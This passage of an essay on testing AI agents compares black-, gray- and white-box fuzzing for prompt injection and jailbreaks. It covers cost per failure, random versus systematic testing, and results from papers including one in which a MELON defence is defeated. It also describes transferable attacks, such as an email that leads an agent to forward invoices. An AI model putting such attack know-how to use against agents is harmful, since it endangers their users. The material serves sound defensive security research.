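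White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern. An auditor with access to the activations can check whether any classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If none can, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers. Auditors with the weights can also train the model further, which may reveal harmful abilities that safety training hid rather than removed.

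*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It notes that black-box access works on any model and carries less risk than stronger access. It leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers disagree mostly about the default level of access.

A more direct objection is that much of the evidence that gradients produce stronger attacks comes from image models, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. Text consists of separate tokens, which don't allow such small adjustments. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but they defend white-box attacks as a complement because these find unintelligible strings that a black-box search would probably miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current gradient-based attacks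 on language models unreliable and generally recommends methods that work directly on text.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the arguments about separate parts, hidden abilities and evidence of absence. For agents, gray-box testing deals with the problem of separate parts without requiring the weights, since a log can record what each filter and tool did. It doesn't provide evidence of absence, because a gray-box fuzzer that finds nothing shows only that its own search found no failures within its budget. Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose what access they had. This would help readers of fuzzing results too, because "no failures found" is weaker evidence when the tester could see less of the system.

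### Cost per failure

The expected cost of finding a failure is

cost per failure = cost per run / probability that a run exposes a failure.

Feedback from traces lowers the cost of finding a failure if it raises the share of runs that expose one by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of a run. Suppose a run costs $0.50 and 1% of runs expose a failure, so each failure costs $50 to find. If having a language model read the trace raises the cost of a run to $0.60, more than 1.2% of runs must expose a failure to bring the cost per failure below $50. At 2%, a failure costs $30. At 1.1%, it costs about $55, which is more than without the trace.

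In VeriGrey's ablation, feedback raised the number of successful injection tasks by about 19% with the same limit on runs. Judged by successful tasks per unit of cost, feedback would be worth using if it added less than about 19% to the cost of a run.

Setting up the logging also has a one-off cost. If it takes $1,000 of an engineer's time and each failure then costs $30 instead of $50, the tester recovers the money after 50 failures. A team that tests every release would probably recover the cost, but one that only wants to know whether its agent can fail at all might reasonably skip the logging.

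White-box testing can cost less per query because the tester can score a prompt without running the whole agent. According to Nasr and colleagues, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard white-box attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token string. One attack would cost $128,000 if each query were a $0.50 agent run, but about $26 if each were a single pass through the model costing a hundredth of a cent. The cheaper method is useful only if the score predicts what the full agent will do.

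The cost of a run should also include calls to the model that writes the attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 black-box jailbreak methods on chat models and counted calls to the target separately from calls to the attacking model. One method, ReNeLLM, averaged only 3.9 target calls per request but made many calls to its own rewriting model. That would save money if the target were an expensive agent, but might not if it were a cheap chatbot.

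### When random testing is the better buy

Researchers studied this trade-off in ordinary software long before anyone fuzzed agents. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) asked how much time a tester can spend analysing a program before random testing becomes the better choice. Marcel Böhme later worked on AFLGo and VeriGrey.

The model divides a program's possible inputs into groups, and the inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. A random tester picks inputs blindly and takes one unit of time per test, but it often picks from a group it has already tested. A systematic tester analyses the program to test each group exactly once and takes c units of time per test. The goal is to test groups that together contain a share x of all inputs.

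The calculation is short if there are k groups of equal size. After n random tests, the expected share covered is

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/k),

so the random tester needs about k × ln(1/(1 − x)) units of time to cover a share x. The systematic tester needs c × k × x. The systematic tester is therefore faster only if

c < ln(1/(1 − x)) / x.

To cover 90% of inputs, c has to be below about 2.6. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 26. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper limit of

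c = 1 / (e × (x − x²)),

which is about 4.1 at 90%, or 41 milliseconds. If systematic tests take longer than that, they expect random testing to get there first. The limit is generous. At 99% coverage it allows c to reach 37, but in their simulations systematic testing never stayed ahead once c exceeded 7.

In the earlier example, reading the trace raised the cost of a run from $0.50 to $0.60, so c is 1.2, well within these limits. But no real fuzzer matches Böhme and Paul's idealized systematic tester. Two prompts that lead to the same tool calls can belong to different groups, because an agent may be close to obeying one and far from obeying the other.

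The model also assumes that an input that fails once always fails, which isn't true of agents. If an agent obeys an injection in 30% of runs, a single test will usually miss the failure, and the tester needs nine runs for a 96% chance of seeing it. Having to run every test nine times removes much of a systematic tester's advantage over a random one, which sometimes repeats tests by chance.

Spending more time on each test is easier to justify when failures are rare. One of Böhme and Paul's simulations had 1,000 groups, a few huge and most tiny. Errors occurred in 20 of the groups, most of them tiny. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find at least as many. A well-defended agent probably resembles this case, since most prompts fail in ordinary ways and the few that work are unusual.

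Böhme and Paul also propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once that is likely to find more per unit of time. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods or beat both. An agent tester could similarly log every run from the start, which costs almost nothing, and pay for a model to read the traces only once new failures become rare.

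The results in *Fair ASR* are evidence against using a fixed rule for when to switch methods. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the guided search TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five target calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%, so on this model it would have been better to start with TAP and switch to Best-of-N. On GPT-4o, TAP still led after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. Testers should therefore compare methods on the model they use, with the number of target calls they can make.

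### Which approach finds more?

Success rates from different papers can't show how the three approaches compare, because the papers use different benchmarks, models and budgets. Papers also label the same method differently. *Fair ASR* (He et al.) lists the jailbreak method AutoDAN among its black-box attacks, *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls it gray-box, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses it as a white-box attack.

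Success rates can also differ greatly between methods with the same access. Ma and colleagues gave five black-box injection attacks the same number of agent runs. With no defence, their own attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, while the best of the other four, which included AgentVigil, succeeded 23.1% of the time. Against a defence called DataFilter, the figures were 33.4% and 5.7%. How much better a gray-box method looks than black-box testing could therefore depend on which black-box attack it is compared with.

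*The Attacker Moves Second* is the broadest comparison of attack types. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

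They chose attacks to suit each defence, so no defence faced all four types. Eight of the 12 faced both the search and the human contestants. Only RPO, which adds specially optimised text to the prompt to block jailbreaks, faced two types of automated attack, gradients and reinforcement learning. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. The score that guided the reinforcement-learning attack used the model's token probabilities, so in effect this compares white-box and gray-box access. Both attacks nearly always worked, so the result is weak evidence of which would do better against a stronger defence.

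The search and the human contestants attempted the same 29 AgentDojo scenarios, with models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Much of that gap is probably due to the number of people trying. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search also had only one attempt per scenario, and its results varied a lot between attempts.

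Access doesn't explain the gap either, because both sides had feedback from inside the run. The contestants watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The search received the agent's outputs as text and a score from 1 to 10 from a second model. Nasr and colleagues chose this feedback because they thought that success or failure alone would make the search essentially random, and that token probabilities weren't useful. The point about token probabilities agrees with Google DeepMind's results on Gemini, but this isn't independent confirmation because several people worked on both studies.

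Two other studies come close to making the missing comparison. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* runs GCG, a white-box method, and TAP, a black-box method, on AgentDojo. It uses open-weight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models so that GCG can compute gradients, but it includes no gray-box method. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* uses one attack of each kind, but on chat models rather than agents.

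A proper comparison would use an agent built on an open-weight model and give every version of the fuzzer the same starting prompts and mutator. One version would use only outcomes, another would also use traces, and a third would also use activations and gradients. The budget should be set in dollars, because a white-box fuzzer can score thousands of prompts for the price of one agent run. The results should cover several budgets, since *Fair ASR* shows that the ranking can change with the budget.

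### Finding an attack and using it

A failure found with private logs can still matter even if no outsider could have found it, because someone may not need the logs to use the attack once it is known.

| What the tester found | Needed to find it | Needed to use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An email that makes the agent forward invoices | Tool logs from failed attempts | The user's email address |
| An email that refers to the user's exact request | Tool logs and the request | The address and a correct guess at the request |
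| A string of random-looking tokens that triggers a tool call | Gradients | A web page the agent will read |
| A change to the model's activations that makes it obey | The model's weights | Control of the machine that runs the model |

Using private logs doesn't make a finding unrealistic. The tester needed logs to arrive at the wording of the invoice email, but the email works for anyone who sends it. An outsider might reach the same wording by luck or persistence, or learn it from a leak.

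*The Attacker Moves Second* tests MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as caused by injected text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the paper's attack search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about its design. With full information, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it found text that made the agent behave differently in the two runs. Anyone could then have planted that text without knowing the design. The 76% success rate also shows that keeping the design secret would have given little protection.

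The email that refers to the user's exact request needs more care, because the attack may fail if the attacker guesses the request wrongly. A tester can check this by replacing every detail an outsider couldn't know with a plausible guess and running the attack again. If the success rate drops sharply, the weakness still exists, but exploiting it requires inside knowledge.

An email or web page cannot change a model's activations directly. Casper and colleagues still consider attacks that change activations directly useful, because a model that withstands them is probably also robust to attacks through its inputs. A developer should treat them as a stress test and not list them as security holes.

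How hard an attack is to find still matters when deciding what to fix first. Suppose a developer finds an injection in 100 runs with logs and estimates that an outsider would need 10,000. At $0.50 a run, the outsider would spend $5,000, which might be worth it to attack an agent that pays invoices but probably not one that only rearranges a calendar.

That estimate fails if the attacker can test attacks on another copy of the agent. Anyone can install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw and log its tool calls, so an outsider can have the same gray-box access as its developers. The attacker can then use the finished text against other people's copies without needing their logs.

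Attacks can also transfer between models, so a company can't dismiss white-box attacks just because its own model's weights are secret. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box attack on an open model and reusing the result. In NeuronFuzz, Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights of one model, develops jailbreaks on it, and needs only ordinary access to the final target. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* likewise builds its injections with a substitute model, and calls its method black-box because it takes no information from the model it attacks.

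Transfer is unreliable, though, as AgentVigil's poor results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. A developer who hears of an attack on another model should test it on their own agent. At $0.50 a run, 20 attempts cost $10, and if the attack works 20% of the time, the developer has about a 99% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

### Sharing traces with outside testers

A company can read its own traces freely, but sharing them with an outside tester can expose sensitive information. Traces of real use contain customers' messages and files. Any trace may also reveal the company's prompts and tool definitions, which a competitor would like to see, and exactly how a defence reacts to an attack.

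The privacy problem is the easiest to reduce. The company can give the tester a copy of the agent with invented users and data, like those in AgentDojo, so that the traces contain nothing about real customers. However, testing with a tidy invented inbox may miss failures that occur only among years of real messages.

Protecting company secrets is harder. Casper and colleagues discuss this problem for model weights and suggest several safeguards:

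- Auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model.
- They can develop those analyses on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one.
- They can work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules can punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

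Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make auditors no riskier than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

The first of these safeguards would suit traces well, because a fuzzer often needs little of the trace. VeriGrey decides which prompts to keep by checking only whether a sequence of tool calls is new. The company could run that check on its own servers and send the tester a yes or no. VeriGrey's mutator also reads the tool calls, so it would have to run on the company's side too, and the tester might not see the finished prompts unless the company released them.

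Even limited answers can leak information over many queries. A tester who learns which prompts produce new tool calls could gradually work out what tools the agent has. Similarly, Casper and colleagues warn that sharing certain products of a model's weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. They consider it an open problem to design a secure interface that is flexible enough for a thorough audit. Until someone solves it, a company could start outside testers with black-box access and release traces only for scenarios where the testers get stuck.
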